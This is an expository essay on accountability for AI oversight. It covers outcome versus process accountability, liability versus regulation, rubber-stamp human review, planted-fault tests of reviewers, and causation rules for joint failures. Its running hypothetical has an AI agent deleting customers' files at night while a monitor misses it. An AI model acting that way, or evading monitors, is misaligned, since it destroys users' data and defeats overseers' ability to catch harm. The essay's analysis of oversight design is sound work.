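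Workplace evidence is scarcer. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* covered 3,266 managers at one company, who rated 17,149 employees. It found no evidence that making managers accountable narrowed racial gaps in the ratings. Telling people they will have to explain themselves is evidently not enough to improve every kind of judgment.

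The strongest result for outcome accountability comes from a forecasting tournament that a U.S. intelligence research agency sponsored in 2014 and 2015. The experiment ran for ten months with about 1,850 people and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be accountable for their accuracy, their process, or an equal mix of the two. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and the other half on ratings of the forecasters' written reasons.

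The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

$$B=\sum_i (f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability a forecaster gave to answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that answer proved correct and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% guess on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome-accountability group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process-accountability group 0.33. The gap between the outcome and process groups grew over time, which suggests forecasters learned more from answering for results. The difference between individual forecasters was much smaller, about 0.02.

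One clear advantage of process accountability was that its written reasons led readers to change their own forecasts more often (10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% under outcome accountability). This would help a team that has to learn from one reviewer's discoveries.

The tournament was a favourable setting for outcome accountability because forecasters got clear results about three times a month. Serious harm from an AI system is usually much rarer. If a reviewer skips three checks a month and each skip has a 1% chance of causing harm, the first harm will take nearly three years on average to occur. By then the reviewer may have concluded that the checks are useless. A company can provide faster feedback by planting harmless faults and scoring reviewers on how many they find. This is still outcome accountability, but the outcome is finding faults rather than avoiding harm.

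### When skipping a check pays

Suppose a check costs a company $2,000, and skipping it has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm to other people. The expected harm from skipping it is $10,000, so the company ought to do the check. But if the law caps the penalty at $100,000 and applies it only after harm, skipping the check costs the company an expected $1,000, so a company that cares only about money will skip it.

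More generally, such a company does the check only if

$$c<p\,q\,\min(H,A)$$

where $c$ is the cost of the check, $p$ is the chance that skipping it causes harm, and $q$ is the chance that the company has to pay if harm occurs. $H$ is the amount of harm, and $A$ is the most the company could have to pay. If the company always has to pay after harm, the cap must be above $200,000 to make the check worthwhile. Without a cap, the company will still skip the check if victims succeed less than one time in five. A but-for test that victims can rarely satisfy therefore weakens the incentive as much as a low cap does.

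The economist Steven Shavell identified both weaknesses. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares making people pay for harm with regulating their conduct in advance. The choice depends on whether they could pay in full, whether anyone would sue them, what each approach would cost to administer, and whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk. Shavell (2005) adds that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do will take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too often. By the same logic, an AI company with few assets might release an agent that a richer company would hold back, and raising the fine would not help if the company could not pay it.

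Penalizing the skipped check itself avoids this problem. Suppose a regulator audits one check in ten and fines the company $25,000 for each one it finds missing. The expected fine for skipping a check is then $2,500, which is more than the check costs, even though the fine itself is only a quarter of the cap. A small fine can deter the company because skipping a check carries a one-in-ten chance of being fined, compared with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing harm.

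However, the regulator needs to know which checks are worth doing. If skipping this one raised the chance of harm by only 0.1 percentage points, the company would spend $2,000 to prevent an expected $1,000 of harm. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, also from 1984, Shavell concludes that neither approach is always better and that using both is generally best. Liability gives a company a reason to deal with risks the regulator has not noticed, while regulation still works when the company could not pay for the harm.

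### Checks done for show

Punishing people for missing checks may lead them to record checks they never made. Clicking "approve" without reading takes almost no effort, and an auditor who looks only for the approval will not notice. Patil and colleagues report that critics of process accountability worry that it turns into a ritual that employees use to excuse poor results.

Ben Green made a similar argument in 2022 about policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view that such policies generally fail to fix the algorithms' basic flaws, while making the algorithms look legitimate and protecting agencies and suppliers from accountability. If he is right, a check done for show can be worse than no check, because it makes people less likely to demand a real one.

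Chiodo and colleagues propose classifying oversight by how much a person can change. In their example of a route-planning app, a driver who can only accept or ignore one suggested route is doing *trivial monitoring*. A driver who chooses among several routes has some influence, and one who answers questions throughout the planning has much more. The label "trivial" may undervalue the power to say no, because an overseer who can only stop a dangerous AI agent still has the power that matters most in an emergency, if they can recognise the danger in time.

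That condition is often hard to meet. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They argue that overseers need to understand the system, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. An overseer who lacks these conditions may be there mainly to take the blame.

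A rule that only requires a person to approve each action is therefore too weak. It should also require the company to give that person enough time and information, and to show that the approvals depend on what the person sees. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a high rate doesn't necessarily mean rubber-stamping. OpenAI's reviewing agent approved nearly every request in the company's illustrative snapshot but refused most of the artificial test cases.

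Planted faults are more informative here too. If a careful reviewer finds 80% of them, the chance of missing five in a row is about 0.03%, so a reviewer who misses five in a row is probably not looking. The test works only if reviewers cannot recognise the planted faults, and it is weak evidence of whether they would catch real faults that are harder to find.

### Two failures that excuse each other

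Suppose an AI agent starts deleting customers' files at night. The monitor misses it and raises no alarm, and nobody is on duty to answer one. Fixing the monitor alone would have changed nothing, because nobody was there to answer the alarm. Having someone on duty would also have changed nothing if the monitor still raised no alarm. So neither failure counts as a cause of the loss under the but-for test, even though the files would have been safe if the company had corrected both.

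In the deleted files case, preventing the harm required both the monitor and the staff to work correctly, so neither failure was a cause under the but-for test. The Tempe crash was the reverse, because any one of several safeguards could have prevented the death, and the failure of each therefore counts as a cause.

Lawyers usually discuss this problem with the example of a mechanic who fails to repair a car's brakes and a driver who then never presses them (Fischer, 1992, *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*). Each can argue that the crash would have happened anyway, the mechanic because the driver never braked and the driver because the brakes wouldn't have worked.

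Writers often trace the example to an Alabama case, *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928). A company rented a car to Bertie Green, who hit and injured a woman named Adams. She sued the company for renting out a car with defective brakes. The company had evidence that Green had driven fast over a crowded crossing without trying to brake. Alabama's highest court held that a rental company has a duty to other road users to inspect its cars, but it reversed the judgment because the trial judge had refused to give the jury two instructions the company wanted.

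The legal scholar Richard Wright says that people often misdescribe this case as one in which the brakes were defective but the company escaped liability because the accident would have happened anyway. He reads the court as holding that the evidence was insufficient to prove a defect. The court did describe the evidence about the brakes as being in "irreconcilable conflict", but it reversed because of the refused instructions, which its opinion does not quote. It seems to have thought the company should win if the driver's failure to brake, rather than a defect, caused the injury. It did not clearly decide who should win if the brakes were defective and the driver also failed to use them.

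One repair is to count both failures when each was enough to cause the harm. For example, under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a victim has a valid claim if two wrongful acts cause an injury at the same time and either alone would have been enough (Sebok, 2024).

Wright's more general solution is the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), one of several tests compared in Wright (2001). A failure counts as a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without the failure. The deletion command and the monitor's silence were together enough to destroy the files, because no one would respond without an alarm. The command alone would not have been enough, so the monitor's miss is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the empty desk.

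This fits the intuition that two failures should not cancel each other out, but the NESS test remains controversial. Kress (2001) argues that the test, once clarified, faces fundamental objections. Even people who accept the idea can disagree about the brakes. One might say that a defect in brakes nobody pressed never had a chance to do anything, but Wright thinks that the brakes, if defective, were a cause of the accident. The test can also mislead anyone deciding what to repair. If the desk is always empty, a better monitor would save no files, but the test still counts the monitor's miss as a cause.

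If one company was responsible for both the monitor and the staff, a simpler solution is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had done everything it was supposed to do. The files would then have been safe, so the company's failures, taken together, pass the ordinary but-for test. This works less well when separate parties failed, such as a rental company and a driver, because neither had a duty to do the other's job.

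A risk standard usually avoids the problem. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of attacks and the desk is empty 10% of the time, independently. The protection fails 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Fixing either one completely would reduce this to 10%, so each weakness adds 9 percentage points, even though neither repair alone would have helped on a night when both failed. But if the desk is always empty, fixing the monitor doesn't reduce the risk. The monitor's owners have an excuse to wait until someone fixes the staffing, so the company should assess the two together.

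### What a proof threshold does to the overseer

The 100 missed changes involve a milder version of this problem, because the staff ignored some of the monitor's warnings. How many of the 10 damaging changes count against the monitor depends on what someone has to prove.

| Rule | Harms counted if staff act on 60% of warnings | Harms counted if staff act on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The victim must show that a warning would more likely than not have prevented the harm | 10 | 0 |
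| Each harm counts in proportion to the chance that a warning would have prevented it | 6 | 4 |
| The overseer must disprove any contribution | 10 | 10 |

The more-likely-than-not rule can discourage improvement, because a company whose staff ignore most warnings can use that fact as a defence. If it trains its staff to take warnings more seriously and the response rate rises from 40% to 60%, it goes from paying for none of these harms to paying for all of them.

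This defence is weak if the staff work for the same company and should have acted on the warnings. The baseline should then be a monitor that warns and staff who respond, and by that standard all 10 harms were avoidable. The response rate is a better defence for an outside firm that supplies only the monitor and has no control over the staff.

Requiring the overseer to prove that it did not contribute to a harm removes the sudden jump at 50%, but it also penalizes the overseer for the 4 to 6 harms that a warning would not have prevented. If the overseer faces no penalty for false alarms, it may flag almost everything, which would teach staff to ignore its warnings.

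Counting each harm in proportion gives the right expected total. It is probably the fairest of the three rules for an outside supplier if there is good evidence about the response rate. Victims may find it less satisfying, since each would receive 60% or 40% of their loss even though a warning would have prevented either all of it or none.

### Unlawful without proof of bias

A process standard doesn't need a response rate. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against a police force for failing to check an AI system, although nobody had proved that the system was biased.

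South Wales Police used cameras and facial recognition software to compare people in public places with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this in court. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies may affect equality between groups. The court held that the force had breached this duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

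A lower court had found no breach, partly because there was no firm evidence of bias. But the lack of such evidence was only weak evidence that the software was fair, since the force had not investigated. The manufacturer kept the details of its training data secret. The force also deleted the data of people who triggered no alert, so no one could tell from its records what share of each group the software had wrongly matched.

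The force pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court did not think this was enough, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. It described the equality duty as one of process rather than outcome, because good procedures tend to lead to better decisions and make public bodies accountable whatever the result. The court also ruled for Bridges because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to use the cameras.

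In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published tests of a later version of the software. It found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex at a match threshold of 0.6. At lower thresholds, which accept weaker matches, the software wrongly matched Black people more often. The first result does not show that the missing check was harmless, because the earlier version may have performed differently. The second shows why the force needed the check, since whether the software treated people equally depended on a setting the police could change.
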